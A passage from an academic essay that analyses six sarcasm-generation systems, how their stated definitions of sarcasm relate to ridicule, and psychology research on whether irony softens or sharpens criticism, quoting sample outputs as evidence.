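Of the six systems, SarcasmBot comes closest to having a component for ridicule, because its builders gave it a list of targets and a list of negative traits. But no step records whether a reply mocks anyone, so the program treats the remark about Jim's talent and the one about his piano playing as equally good answers.

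### Praise for bad situations

Mishra, Tater and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *A Modular Architecture for Unsupervised Sarcasm Generation*, call sarcasm an ironic construct "intended to express contempt or ridicule", and cite an online dictionary. Theirs was the first system to turn a plain opinion into a sarcastic one. They built it on a theory that does not mention contempt, in which sarcasm is a clash between positive words and a negative situation. The input must be a negative opinion, and their main example is "I hate it when my bus is late." The program has four modules:

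1. **Neutralise the sentence.** A classifier that tells positive sentences from negative ones gives each word an attention weight, a number that reflects how much the word influenced its decision. The program deletes any word whose weight is more than two standard deviations above the average for the sentence (α > μ + 2σ). This removes "hate" and leaves "bus is late".
2. **Add positive sentiment.** A neural network, which has learned to put positive words back into sentences that lost them, produces something like "I love when bus is late."
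3. **Find a negative situation.** A search engine looks through a list of unpleasant situations for the one that best matches the input, and finds "waiting for the bus".
4. **Write the sarcastic sentence.** Another network receives the keywords from the previous two modules and writes "Absolutely love waiting for the bus."

Mishra and colleagues compiled the list of situations automatically. They began with the word "love" and collected phrases of up to five words that followed it in sarcastic sentences. They kept a phrase if more than half of its appearances were in sarcastic sentences rather than ordinary text. They then used those phrases to find more positive expressions, and those expressions to find more situations, until they found nothing new.

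The list includes "getting yelled at by people", "canceled at short notice" and "getting overdraft statements in mail". These are mostly the speaker's own misfortunes. The method makes this likely, because people who write that they love being yelled at are usually complaining about their own day. The list also contains "getting hiv" and "born not breathing", which could produce a cruel joke if the search engine matched them to the wrong complaint.

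Training the program's last module could introduce contempt less visibly. Mishra and colleagues trained this network partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program generates many candidates and adjusts towards those that earn a high reward. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence was sarcastic. That classifier had learned from about 306,000 sarcastic sentences, many of them from Reddit. If mockery was common in those sentences, the classifier may have learned to score it highly, but a single score does not separate mockery from other signs of sarcasm.

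The sample outputs contain little mockery. A complaint about unfinished homework became "worrying about finish homework is great." A complaint about the price of swimming lessons in New York became "i am loving the swimming lessons", followed by a garbled remark about the cost. The sarcastic original of the second complaint, written by a person, says that parents have to sacrifice their "first born child" for the lessons. It is much funnier, but it doesn't ridicule anyone either.

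This system fits Loakman and colleagues' assumption fairly well. Its builders state the narrow definition, but they built a program for the broad one.

### A second sentence from elsewhere

Chakrabarty and colleagues use both definitions in one paper. They first write "sarcasm or verbal irony" as if the two were the same, and later quote a definition of sarcasm as "the use of verbal irony to mock someone or show contempt".

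The contempt in the second definition affects Chakrabarty and colleagues' program, R3, only by determining the direction in which it reverses valence. A speaker can reverse valence in either direction, by calling an ugly outfit great or a beautiful dress ugly. They reason that because sarcasm serves to mock, it usually expresses a positive sentiment about something negative. R3 therefore only makes negative sentences positive.

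The name R3 stands for "reverse, retrieve, and rank". Given the sentence "I inherited unfavorable genes from my mother", the program works as follows:

1. **Reverse.** It looks for negative words in a dictionary of sentiment scores and replaces them with opposites. If it finds none, it deletes a "not" instead. Here it produces "I inherited great genes from my mother."
2. **Retrieve.** It gives the main words of the input to COMET, a language model that makes commonsense inferences, and asks what they cause. COMET answers "to be ugly". The program then searches an online collection of example sentences for short ones that begin or end with that idea, and adjusts their pronouns to match the input.
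3. **Rank.** Another language model estimates how strongly each retrieved sentence contradicts the reversed one. The program adds the most contradictory sentence to the end.

The result is "I inherited great genes from my mother. Ugly goes down to the bone."

Nothing in the input was about looks. Its writer might have inherited short sight or a weak heart. COMET associated bad genes with ugliness, the collection happened to contain a sentence about ugliness, and the ranking model rated this sentence as contradicting "great genes". A reader could take the result as calling the writer ugly, or her mother, or both. If the writer had made the joke herself, it might have been harmless self-mockery. None of the three steps represents the mother as someone who could be hurt.

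Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran versions of R3 with parts removed, and the outputs show that the irony came from the reversal and the ridicule from the retrieved sentence. Reversal alone gives "I inherited great genes from my mother", which is ironic but no harsher than the input. Without reversal, the output is only the retrieved sentence, "Ugly goes down to the bone", which is harsh but not ironic. A version that picked a retrieved sentence at random instead of ranking them added "She makes me feel dowdy and ugly." This blames the mother directly, so the choice of retrieved sentence can also change who is ridiculed.

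In a footnote, Chakrabarty and colleagues say that negative intent depends on the target in the input. That explanation works for their example that begins "Our politicians have everything under control" and goes on to warn of anarchy, because the politicians were presumably in the input. The other example complicates it, because the retrieved sentence turned a complaint about genes into a remark about somebody's appearance. A user who types a mild complaint is not responsible for that remark in the way a user who types an insult would be.

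Another input is "It is not fun to date a drug addict." R3 deletes "not" and adds a sentence about a night "in a police cell after his arrest", turning a remark about dating into a joke about a criminal. The same procedure changes "Burnt popcorn is gross" to "Burnt popcorn is lovely. The smell made me want to vomit", which is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Kader, Nujat and colleagues (2023) combined the two designs and added emoji in *When Words Fail, Emojis Prevail*. Their definition is the harshest of the six. They call sarcasm "a humorous tool for mockery and ridicule" and cite a dictionary that gives its purpose as "to hurt someone's feelings" or to criticise something humorously.

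The reversal step adapts the method of Mishra and colleagues, deleting the words with the highest attention weights and then adding positive ones. A newer version of COMET infers an effect of the event on the person involved. The program looks for a sentence about that effect, or has another model write one, and ranks the candidates by contradiction, as R3 does. Finally, it chooses one of 32 emoji to suit the input and the added sentence. For the input "His presentation was bad", the inferred effect was "is criticized by his boss", and the added sentence was about a manager whose boss criticises him after a presentation.

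Most of the printed examples are too garbled to be very hurtful. The program turned "Mom is in a bad mood today" into a Mother's Day greeting and a statement that she is in "a well mood", followed by "She sounded tense and angry." But it rewrote "Home with the flu" as "Happy to be home with the fam" and then added a fragment about being locked up "under the label of being mentally ill".

The input mentioned neither confinement nor mental illness. The fragment seems to come from a serious text and may have been sympathetic on its own, but after a cheerful sentence about staying at home, it looks like a joke about psychiatric patients. Kader and colleagues' definition of sarcasm mentions hurting people's feelings, and their program may well do that here, but no step in it implements that part of the definition.

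*How to Describe Images in a More Funny Way?* applies a similar approach to photographs. It uses Merriam-Webster's definition of sarcasm as bitter and caustic language "usually directed against an individual". The system detects the objects in a picture and writes a caption. If the caption contains a negative word, the system reverses it, turning "a bad rainy day" into "a good rainy day". The COMET model infers a consequence of the scene, and a text generator then writes sentences that contain this consequence and some of the detected objects.

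That leaves about 36 candidates for each picture, on average, and the system ranks them with this formula:

p(y | x, s) ∝ p(x | y, s) · p(s | y) · p(y)

Here x is the image, y is the text and s is the sarcastic style. The three factors on the right measure how well the text fits the image, how sarcastic it is and how grammatical it is. The system estimates sarcasm using the contradiction score from R3. The formula has no term for contempt or for a person the text is directed at.

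One photograph shows a man surfing. The caption contained nothing negative, so the system left it unchanged. COMET inferred a crash, and the text generator wrote, "He was cited as a reckless person in the surfboard incident", and gave the cause as an avoidable crash in 2006. The program invented the incident, the date and the citation. The output is directed against an individual, as the dictionary definition requires, but it is closer to a false accusation than to irony.

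Under a picture of someone flying a kite on a sunny beach, the system added, "They will reduce sunburn and headaches." The paper reads this as sarcasm about the kite-flyers' stupidity, since they may believe that the kite will shield them from the sun. Another reader might see only strange health advice. The paper similarly finds mockery of adults who "always think they are right" in a caption about bananas. In both cases the researchers seem to have supplied most of the ridicule, perhaps because their definition led them to look for a victim. So an output can seem to ridicule somebody partly because of what its reader expects.

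### A theory turned into code

The program in *Chandler* follows Utsumi's theory of failed expectations, which does not require a victim, so it should be the most likely of the six systems to avoid ridicule by design.

If a user writes that she has won a marathon, the program assumes that the speaker had expected the opposite, that she would not win. It never states this expectation, and it makes the same assumption about every message, regardless of what anyone would really have expected.

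The program alludes to Q through something connected with P, which it gets from a version of COMET that generates if-then inferences. Oprea, Wilson and Magdy use four of COMET's relations. If the user won, the four inferences might be that she needed to train hard, that people would see her as competitive, that she probably feels happy, and that she will be congratulated. In this example, the chosen inference, α, is "competitive".

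To make the remark insincere, the program negates α and gets "not competitive". To suggest a negative attitude, it adds emphasis and exclamations from short lists that include "very", "for sure", "Good job" and "Yay!" The result, in the paper's notation, is emotion(¬α), which in English could be "The user is definitely not competitive, yay." The program can also justify the reply by giving this formula and the chain of relations that connects α to Q.

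The winner would probably see that the reply means she is very competitive. It is a clumsy tease, but it is also a kind of ironic praise. The same procedure gave very different results when a user wrote "I ran out of characters", with an emoji of a drooling face:

| Relation | Inference about the user | Chandler's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What the user needed | Knew how to write | "Yay! Good job not knowing how to write." |
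| How others see the user | Unintelligent | "Yay! You're not a very unintelligent person, that's for sure." |
| How the user feels | Embarrassed | "You're not feeling very embarrassed right now, that's for sure. Yay!" |
| What happens next | Sighs in frustration | "You're not really going to sigh in frustration right now", with "Brilliant!" at the end |

The user had probably just reached the length limit for a post. COMET inferred that such a person is unintelligent, and Chandler negated the inference. The literal words are a compliment, but the ironic meaning is that the user is stupid. For the marathon winner, the same steps produced ironic praise. The reply praises the user if COMET returns a flattering word and ridicules the user if it returns an unflattering one, and Chandler does not check which it has received.

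The reply about writing goes wrong in another way. Most people would take "Good job" as insincere and "not knowing how to write" as a sincere accusation, so the negation that was supposed to make the remark ironic makes it an insult. According to the theory, "not knowing how to write" is the insincere part, and the user should understand that she can write perfectly well.

Oprea and colleagues later produced versions of the replies with one device removed. Without the negation, Chandler's reply is "Brilliant! You're a very unintelligent person, that's for sure", an open insult. With the negation but without emphasis or exclamation, it is "You're not unintelligent", which could pass for reassurance. The unkind idea is in all three versions because it came from COMET. The devices taken from the theory of irony only change how openly the reply expresses it.

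Chandler has a fixed target, although the theory does not call for one. Every pattern in the paper's appendix is about "you", so the user is always both addressee and target. The result could be much worse than in the example about characters. If somebody wrote that her father had died and COMET inferred that she felt sad, one pattern would produce "You're not feeling very sad right now, that's for sure. Yay!" Oprea, Wilson and Magdy warned the people who rated the replies that some of the texts might mention the loss of a family member, and that chatbots do not understand which topics are sensitive.

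### Ridicule without a component for it

R3, Chandler, the emoji system and the image system can all produce text that ridicules or demeans somebody, although none has a step that represents ridicule. In the clearest cases, the ridicule came from material the builders had borrowed. COMET connected bad genes with ugliness and a length limit with low intelligence, and the collection of example sentences supplied remarks that their writers had made about something else. A builder could inspect every rule in R3 without finding an insult, because the insults are in the resources the rules draw on.

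The researchers chose which examples to print, and raters scored the outputs for qualities such as sarcasm, humour and grammar rather than ridicule. We therefore can't tell how often the systems mock somebody. But the examples do show that a system can produce ridicule even when its design leaves ridicule out.

A sentence can make people look ridiculous whether or not anyone meant it to, but the narrow definition of sarcasm that R3's builders quote requires intent. If a program has no intentions, "Ugly goes down to the bone" fails that definition on a strict reading. The sentence may still hurt the mother if she reads it, which is the harm that the definition describes.

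Telling a program who the target is would not solve this. *ViSP* (Wang, Wu and Yin, 2025) describes a newer generator that takes the target as input and learns from a sarcasm score, but neither specifies whether the output should mock anyone. The table compares the definition of sarcasm behind each of the six older systems with the rule its program follows.

| System | Stated definition of sarcasm | Rule the program follows | Does any step model ridicule? |
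|---|---|---|---|
| SarcasmBot (2015) | Implied sentiment differs from literal sentiment, with hostility | Choose one of eight generators and fill in a pattern | Partly: it has lists of targets and negative traits |
| Mishra and colleagues (2019) | Irony intended to express contempt or ridicule | Combine positive words with a negative situation | No, though its sarcasm score may reward mockery |
| R3 (2020) | Verbal irony used to mock or show contempt | Make a negative sentence positive and add a contradictory one | No: the builders say they do not model negative intent |
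| Chandler (2021) | Indirect display of a failed expectation and displeasure at it | Negate an inference about the user and add exclamations | No, but the user is always the target |
| Image system (2022) | Bitter, caustic language, usually against an individual | Add an imagined consequence to a caption and rank the results | No |
| Emoji system (2023) | A humorous tool for mockery and ridicule | Make a negative sentence positive, then add a contradictory one and an emoji | No |

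## Does defining sarcasm as irony remove the problem?

Loakman and colleagues make their argument in a few sentences. Written out in steps, it is:

1. In the traditional sense, sarcasm is verbal irony intended to ridicule someone or something.
2. It would be undesirable for a generator to ridicule people in a hurtful way.
3. Papers on sarcasm generation do not systematically discuss how sarcasm relates to verbal irony.
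4. So one has to assume that these papers use "sarcasm" to mean verbal irony.

They also say that it "makes sense to consider irony and sarcasm to be the same thing", citing "pragmatic reasons" and "conceptual changes". The conceptual change is the shift in everyday usage, for which their evidence is weak. They don't explain the pragmatic reasons. They may be repeating that hurtful generators are undesirable, or may mean convenience, since they have just noted that research on irony often includes sarcasm and treats the two as the same.

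This conclusion can be read in three ways. "One has to assume" sounds like a claim about what earlier researchers meant, while "it makes sense to consider" sounds like advice on how to use the word "sarcasm" in future. Because the argument appeals to the harm that ridicule does, a developer could also read it as a way to prevent that harm. Evidence for one reading may not support the others.

### What earlier researchers meant

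As a claim about earlier papers, the argument has a gap between steps 2 and 4. Even if hurtful ridicule is undesirable, someone may still have built a program that produces it, or had it in mind when they wrote "sarcasm". To close the gap, Loakman and colleagues would need to add the premise that researchers don't knowingly build systems that might hurt people.

That premise is false of at least one paper they cite. People rating the replies in *Chandler* first had to confirm that they would see "potentially offensive, harmful, or hurtful content". Oprea, Wilson and Magdy also say they made their program explain its replies partly because sarcasm can be offensive. They presumably did not want to hurt anyone, but they expected that some replies might. They dealt with this through warnings and explanations, not by defining "sarcasm" as harmless.

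Step 3 relies on two papers, *Chandler* and the one by Mishra and colleagues. Mishra and colleagues do state the traditional relation between sarcasm and irony, though only in a phrase.

Even if researchers left "sarcasm" undefined, that would not support the conclusion. Readers normally take an unexplained word in its standard sense, and by step 1 the standard sense of "sarcasm" includes ridicule. Loakman and colleagues accept something like this principle. In their recommendations for evaluations, they ask researchers to say explicitly when they use a term with a widely accepted definition "in a non-standard way". A defender could answer that the broad sense has become the standard one, but then the argument would rest entirely on the change in usage and not on the point about hurtful generators.

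The clearest counterexample is the paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which step 3 does not mention. They use "sarcasm" and "irony" interchangeably in their introduction, but in a footnote they contrast sarcastic outputs with merely ironic ones, which would make no sense if they always meant the same thing by the two words.

The researchers' choice of theory is a better argument for the same conclusion. In *A Unified Theory of Irony and Its Computational Formalization* (1996), Utsumi asks which properties distinguish irony from remarks that are not ironic, and he still frames the question in terms of irony three years later in *How Is Irony Distinguished from Nonirony?* Oprea, Wilson and Magdy say they chose his theory because it distinguishes sarcasm from non-sarcasm, which is Utsumi's distinction with only the noun changed. They also rejected the rival theories for stating conditions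 that were neither necessary nor sufficient for sarcasm. If they had thought that sarcasm also required ridicule, Utsumi's theory would have had the same fault, and they would probably have said so.

R3 also offers some support. Its builders left negative intent out of the model, and they don't mention contempt in their list of five characteristics of sarcasm. But they say they were simplifying the problem, so leaving out negative intent doesn't show that they think sarcasm lacks it.

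This argument does not depend on what would be desirable. It is convincing for *Chandler* and inconclusive for R3, but it fails for SarcasmBot and the emoji system, whose builders included hostility and hurt feelings in their definitions of sarcasm. Readers therefore cannot make one assumption about the whole field, and they have little need to, because most of these papers state their definition.

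### A convention for future papers

Researchers could also agree to call all verbal irony "sarcasm". Because this would be a convention, it could be more or less useful but not false.

The best evidence for defining sarcasm as irony comes from a study that treated the two separately. In *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data*, Majer, Barić and colleagues (2026) had two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, write ironic and sarcastic tweets as extra training material for programs that detect irony and sarcasm. The models worked from tweets by people, sorted into iSarcasm's categories, where sarcasm criticises an addressee and irony does not obviously do so.

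Twelve volunteers who worked in language technology then labelled 350 tweets as ironic, sarcastic or neutral. Three volunteers judged each tweet, without knowing that a machine had written some of them. The table shows how they labelled the 280 tweets that were supposed to be ironic or sarcastic.

| Tweets | Labelled ironic | Labelled sarcastic | Labelled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony written by people | 19 | 25 | 26 |
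| Sarcasm written by people | 19 | 27 | 24 |
| Irony written by a model | 27 | 15 | 28 |
| Sarcasm written by a model | 28 | 36 | 6 |

The two rows for tweets by people are almost identical, so the volunteers' labels gave hardly any information about whether a tweet came from the irony or the sarcasm category. The volunteers correctly labeled 25 percent of people's ironic tweets and 40 percent of people's sarcastic tweets, while guessing among the three labels would give about 33 percent. They did better on the models' sarcasm, at 52 percent, perhaps because it was more obvious. They called only 6 of those 70 tweets neutral.

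If people who work with language for a living can't separate the categories, a convention that merges them would save a lot of fruitless labelling. This is a stronger practical argument than anything in the 2023 review, but a distinction can matter even when it is hard to draw. Some poisonous mushrooms are hard to tell from edible ones, and shops still shouldn't sell them under one name. The difference may also be hard to see in a single tweet, because a reader often can't tell whether "you" refers to somebody who will see the tweet, or what that person has done.

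Loakman and colleagues equate sarcasm with irony but do not keep to that convention. Two sentences later, they write that tasks "concerning sarcasm specifically" require evaluators to discern "the aggressive tone", which the train remark does not have. Later they say that training should give all evaluators the same definition, and their example is teaching them to distinguish "between general verbal irony and sarcasm specifically", which would be impossible if the two were the same.

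They could reply that these remarks are about sarcasm written by people, which is often aggressive. That would explain the demand they make of evaluators who label tweets for detection, but they make the same demand of evaluators who judge generated sarcasm. A developer who followed all their advice would build a program to produce harmless irony and then have its output judged by people looking for aggression.

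Their request for explicit definitions is more useful than the convention. One sentence, such as "we use 'sarcasm' for any verbal irony", would tell readers and evaluators what the researchers meant. Researchers who study harm would still need a category for irony that ridicules people, even if they called it "ironic ridicule".

### Protection from ridicule

Renaming an existing program's output does not change the output. If the SarcasmBot paper used "verbal irony" in place of "hostility", the program would still generate the remark that Jim is a film star minus talent.

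General language models are a partial exception, because a developer can put the definition in the prompt. Majer and colleagues tried prompts with and without definitions from iSarcasm. With one example tweet in the prompt, adding the definition slightly lowered the variety of the sarcastic tweets, from 0.780 to 0.768 for GPT-4o and from 0.820 to 0.787 for Llama, on a scale where higher means more varied. Majer and colleagues did not measure how many of the tweets ridiculed somebody. If the definition did affect that number, it might well have increased it, since iSarcasm defines sarcasm as critical of an addressee.

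Even a program that follows the broad definition perfectly can still write any remark that is sarcasm in the narrow sense, including the perfume remark. Every such remark is also verbal irony, so it counts as sarcasm under the broad definition too. Moving from the narrow definition to the broad one therefore allows more harmless remarks without excluding any harmful ones.

Some of the examples that Loakman and colleagues give of irony *without* sarcasm still seem to mock people. In one, the writer says that it has been "a great week for dictators" and congratulates North Korea and Cuba. Loakman and colleagues explain that, to see the irony, the reader has to know that people don't sincerely applaud somebody they call a dictator. Most readers would probably also think that the writer is making fun of the two governments. In another example, the writer pretends to be surprised that something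 can be "80% halal", when food is normally either halal or not. The joke seems aimed at whoever made the claim, but a Muslim reader who came across it among people hostile to Muslims might suspect that it was aimed at Muslims.

Utsumi's theory points the same way. It doesn't mention ridicule, but it does have a place for somebody to blame. Utsumi sorts the situations that give rise to irony by why the speaker's expectation failed:

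| Why the expectation failed | Example | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody got in the way of the action that would have fulfilled it | Candy bakes a pizza because she is hungry, and her husband eats it all. She says, "I'm not hungry at all." | The husband |
| Somebody did not do what would have fulfilled it | A boy makes a poor job of tidying his room. His mother says that she loves children who keep their rooms clean. | The boy |
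| Nobody needed to do anything, but somebody's action spoiled it | Peter breaks his wife's favourite teacup. She thanks him for washing it carefully. | Peter |
| It failed by accident | Nancy and Jane plan a day at the beach, and it storms. Nancy says that the weather is really nice. | Nobody |

In a fifth example, Jesse tells his colleague Peter that he will be promoted first, and Peter answers, "You'd better work harder." So in four of Utsumi's five examples, the speaker addresses the remark to the person who caused the trouble. The formal version of his theory also includes a rule for anger. Roughly, a speaker is angry at someone if that person's blameworthy action prevented something she wanted.

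Five invented examples are not a fair sample of irony, and none of these speakers has to be ridiculing anyone. The mother, for example, may only want a tidy room. But a program that imitated the examples would mostly find fault with its users, even though it followed a theory of plain irony.

The new label might even do harm. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of programs that generate and explain humour, warn that people use "it's just a joke!" as cover for spreading hatred. "It's only irony" could be used the same way. A developer who has defined sarcasm as harmless may also check the program's output less carefully for harm.

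### What a definition would have to exclude

The broad definition has one advantage over the narrow one. It allows for a sarcasm generator that never ridicules anyone, which is a contradiction under the narrow definition. To guarantee that a generator never ridicules anyone, the broad definition would need a further condition that excludes ridicule.

One candidate definition is verbal irony *without the intention to ridicule*. If neither the program nor its developer has any intentions towards the reader, this definition would rule out very little, and most of the unkind outputs of R3 and Chandler would meet it.

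The condition could instead apply to the text, defining sarcasm as verbal irony that a reasonable reader would not take as ridicule of a person. This would exclude the perfume remark and keep the one about the train. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a reasonable reader, and whether to ask the addressee, the target or a bystander. The definition would also exclude much of the sarcasm people enjoy, including teasing between friends, the driver's remark about her own brilliant work after she locked her keys in the car, the jokes about dictators, and R3's line that "Our politicians have everything under control."

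A stricter condition would exclude all criticism of people, whether or not it ridicules them. In Utsumi's scheme, that would leave little besides remarks about accidents, such as the storm at the beach. Even the train remark might not qualify, since railway workers chose to strike. Ironic praise might still be allowed, although hearers sometimes take it for mockery.

Neither condition covers irony that misleads people. Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrate how R3 reverses a sentence by turning "Drunk driving should be taken seriously" into the claim that it should not be. The result ridicules nobody, but a reader who missed the irony would get dangerous advice.

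Exceptions could fix some of this by allowing speakers to mock themselves, friends to mock friends who don't mind, and anyone to mock a government. But the definition would then depend on who is speaking, who the target is and what the target has agreed to. That would make it a rule about acceptable behaviour, and it would be clearer to state it as one. People accept that an offensive joke is still a joke and say that the speaker should not have told it. A developer can likewise use either definition of sarcasm and separately decide which sarcastic remarks the program must not make.

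### Later work

Two of the researchers who wrote the review have since moved in this direction. In 2025, Loakman, Thorne and Lin treat offence as depending on what a program writes and for whom. They recommend fitting humour to its audience and training programs on people's preferences. They also describe a trade-off: a sensitive topic can make a joke funnier to its intended audience and more likely to offend everyone else. No definition of sarcasm would remove that trade-off. They discuss irony and sarcasm as overlapping categories that both depend on violating a norm, which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same. They ask researchers to state in their papers where they stand on generating potentially offensive humour.

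Other recent researchers define sarcasm in different ways. *Sarc7* uses a broad definition, as the 2023 review proposed, but one of its seven types is rude sarcasm aimed at others, so its scheme still includes ridicule. Majer and colleagues distinguish sarcasm from irony and cite the view that sarcasm is "more directed and malevolent". However, when models wrote the tweets that the volunteers judged, the prompt gave no definition, only a short instruction to write ironic or sarcastic tweets and one example.

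## When ridicule hurts, and whom

A developer who keeps the definition of sarcasm unchanged and adds a separate rule against hurtful remarks still has to define "hurtful". The word can refer to a negative tone, the offence someone takes, the pain the target feels, or damage to the target's standing with other people. A rule that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

### Tone, offence, hurt and standing

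A remark has a negative tone if it conveys disapproval. Anyone who hears a remark can take offence if they judge it insulting or out of line. Hurt is the pain the target feels. A remark demeans its target if it lowers the target's standing with others, who may then take the target less seriously or treat them worse.

The joke about flying during a train strike has a negative tone, but few people would take offence at it. People can also take offence when nobody is hurt. If two friends on a bus joke about one of them marinating in perfume, the wearer may laugh while another passenger is appalled on her behalf because he thinks it is bullying. And a person can be hurt without losing any standing. The cook who hears mockery in "Well, you've clearly never cooked before" may be upset all evening, although the friend who said it admires her cooking and nobody else was in the room.

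Ridicule can also damage a target's standing without hurting the target's feelings. Suppose an office worker asks a program for a sarcastic tribute to a colleague's presentations and sends it to everyone except him. The tribute contains only praise. The colleague never reads it, and the people who do are amused rather than offended, but they stop asking him to meet clients. A program that checks for negative words would not flag the tribute, and its readers would raise no objections if surveyed.

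Only the target of a remark can report being hurt by it, but to find out whether the remark demeans the target, researchers have to ask other people what they think of that person. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism*, an article from Northwestern University's business school, describes an experiment that did this. After seeing the football manager José Mourinho either satirised or criticised directly, 185 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, his capacity to act with intention, think at a high level and feel emotions. Such ratings could fall even if Mourinho never saw the satire.

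### Does irony soften criticism?

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1990s about whether irony makes criticism milder or harsher. Dews and Winner (1995), in *Muting the Meaning*, had 80 undergraduates read short stories that ended with either a literal or an ironic insult. The students rated the ironic insults as less critical than the literal ones, the ironic speakers as less annoyed, and the relationship between speaker and target as less damaged. The results were the same whether the target was the addressee or a third person, and whether the characters knew each other or had just met.

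Dews and Winner explain this with their tinge hypothesis, which holds that the literal meaning of an ironic remark colours the intended one. If somebody calls a failure "just terrific", a little of the word's pleasantness remains. The hypothesis also predicts that ironic praise will seem weaker than plain praise, and the 80 students in a second experiment did rate it as less praising. Chandler's teasing reply to the marathon winner might therefore please her less than simple congratulations.

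Colston (1997), in *Salting a Wound or Sugaring a Pill*, found the opposite. In four experiments, undergraduates rated how strongly critical remarks condemned someone, and in many cases irony made the condemnation stronger. "Nice shot", said to a player who has just lost a basketball game by missing a free throw, can be harsher than "Terrible shot".

*On the uses of sarcastic irony* (Toplak and Katz, 2000) also compared sarcastic criticism with direct criticism, in two studies. *Sarcasm in Relationships*, an essay summarising their work, reports 88 undergraduate participants, 64 of them women. Toplak and Katz used more than 19 rating scales. Participants found sarcastic criticism more aggressive, mocking, offensive and critical than direct criticism, and less polite. They also found it funnier and thought the sarcastic speakers were more pleased with themselves.

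In the master's thesis *Pragmatics of Ironic Criticism*, Boylan (2011) looks for the source of the disagreement between Dews and Winner and Colston in how they designed their experiments. Dews and Winner's stories were six sentences long and described the time, place and social setting, while Colston's had only three sentences. Dews and Winner's participants judged the events as outsiders, whereas Colston wrote in the first person. Dews and Winner also measured how annoyed a remark seemed, while Colston measured how strongly it condemned somebody, and a remark could seem less annoyed but still condemn more strongly.

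Boylan then ran two studies of his own, with stories about close friends of the same gender who were chatting in the first study and arguing in the second. Participants imagined the events had happened to them and rated the remarks on six scales. Irony made criticism seem more mocking, but also funnier, more polite and less negative. Boylan reports that Pexman and her colleagues had repeatedly found the same combination of more mockery and more politeness.

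This combination explains much of the dispute, although Toplak and Katz's result for politeness doesn't fit it. Irony can make the tone of a criticism less negative while adding ridicule. A developer who tests a generator only for negative tone might therefore record an improvement when the program is mocking people more.

These experiments also compare ironic criticism only with direct criticism, not with saying nothing, which limits how well they apply to sarcasm generators. The comparison suits a paraphrasing program such as R3, which starts from a complaint that somebody was going to make anyway, but not a program that finds its own targets. The user who told Chandler that she had run out of characters had done nothing to deserve criticism, so Chandler's ironic reply about her intelligence wasn't a softer version of a harsher remark.

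Even when criticism is due, irony does not always protect the person being criticised. Irony about somebody's poor performance tends to spare their dignity, but irony about offensive behaviour mostly helps the speaker, who seems less angry and more in control.

### Friends

Boylan reports that Pexman and Zvaigzne (2004) tested whether sarcasm hurts less between friends by comparing close, supportive relationships with more distant ones. In close relationships, people found ironic criticism funnier and more teasing, thought it had less effect on social status, and considered irony more appropriate.

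But the relationship mattered more for ironic compliments than for ironic insults. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Dews and Winner's finding that familiarity made no difference to how critical an ironic insult seemed. Friendship helps people recognise that "You're hopeless at this", said to the winner of a chess game, is praise, but it may do less to soften an ironic insult to a friend who has played badly.

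Teasing can also be good for a friendship. Kim and Palomares (2022), in *Role of a Bystander in Targets' Perceptions*, cite research in which teasing entertained friends, brought them closer and helped them solve problems. A rule that stopped a program from ever teasing anyone would remove these benefits along with the harm. But a program has no friendship with a first-time user, and one message isn't enough to determine whether that user would welcome a tease.

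### Speaker, target and bystander

People judge the same remark differently depending on whose point of view they take. Toplak and Katz asked participants to take the point of view of the speaker, the target or a bystander, and gave a fourth group no point of view. According to Boylan, participants who imagined themselves as the speaker judged an ironic criticism less negatively than those who imagined being criticised did. Those who took the bystander's view thought the irony was less instructive than direct criticism and saw it as a sign of a poor relationship.

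Each person also has different evidence. The speaker knows why she made the remark, and the target knows how it felt. A bystander may know neither, and often doesn't know whether the two have joked like this for years, while someone who sees only a screenshot knows even less about the exchange.

Bowes and Katz (2011) gave people aggressive arguments, some sarcastic and some not. The sarcastic ones seemed more aggressive to people who took the listener's view, but funnier to people who took the speaker's. Boylan reports that Bowes and Katz also analysed 13 rating scales from earlier research to see which ones rose and fell together. They found four groups, which accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the ratings:

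- the effect on the victim;
- the speaker's intention to be funny and socially aggressive;
- how clearly and effectively the criticism hurt;
- how far a close friendship helped to resolve the conflict.

The effect on the victim and the speaker's intention to be funny therefore vary somewhat independently, and a remark can score highly on both. Reviewers disagree about which side of the older dispute Bowes and Katz's study supports. Boylan lists it among studies in which irony reduced criticism, while *The emotional impact of verbal irony* (Filik, Brightman and colleagues, 2017) lists it among those in which irony increased the target's negative emotions.

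Filik and colleagues suspected that the disagreement arose partly because questionnaires give people time to reflect. They recorded the eye movements of 28 people reading short stories. In one, Charlie struggles to open a jar, and Ray tells him either "You're so weak" or "You're so strong." The next sentence says either that Charlie felt this was a very mean thing to say or that Ray had intended it to be mean. Readers who already expect Charlie to be hurt should get past the word "mean" quickly.

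In the version about Charlie's feelings, readers moved past the emotion word faster after the ironic remark than after the literal one, taking an average of 252 milliseconds compared with 298, including any time spent looking back. They read the rest of the sentence more slowly after irony, taking 579 milliseconds compared with 454, which may mean they had begun to doubt that an ironic remark would hurt so much.

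In a second experiment with 28 other readers, the characters were amused instead of hurt. By the end of the sentence, readers found amusement easier to accept after irony than after literal criticism. But they found it harder to accept that the target was amused than that the speaker meant to be amusing. Filik and colleagues conclude that people first expect ironic criticism to hurt more than literal criticism, and then expect it to hurt less once they have considered why the speaker used irony.

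The two-stage account is plausible and reconciles some of the conflicting results, but the experiments had few participants, most of them young women. They also measured what readers expected fictional characters to feel. Other experiments with stories have much the same limitation, including Boylan's, in which people imagined themselves as targets. Nobody in these experiments had just been insulted about a real weakness, and it is harder to see the humor in an insult about one's own life than in one about a fictional character like Charlie.

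Research on teasing suggests that speakers misjudge how their remarks will affect people. A tease usually reverses sarcastic criticism, because its words are negative and the teaser does not mean them literally. Kruger, Gordon and Kuban (2006), in *Intentions in Teasing*, note that teasers try to signal that they are "just kidding" with gestures, facial expressions or tone of voice. Targets often don't recognise these good intentions, which do little to change how they feel about the tease.

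A teaser who relies on a friendly tone will therefore tend to underestimate the hurt. Friendliness is even harder to convey in writing, which lacks tone of voice and facial expressions. An emoji can replace some of these cues, but the emoji system described earlier chose its emoji to fit the text, not to reassure the reader.

### Sarcasm about groups

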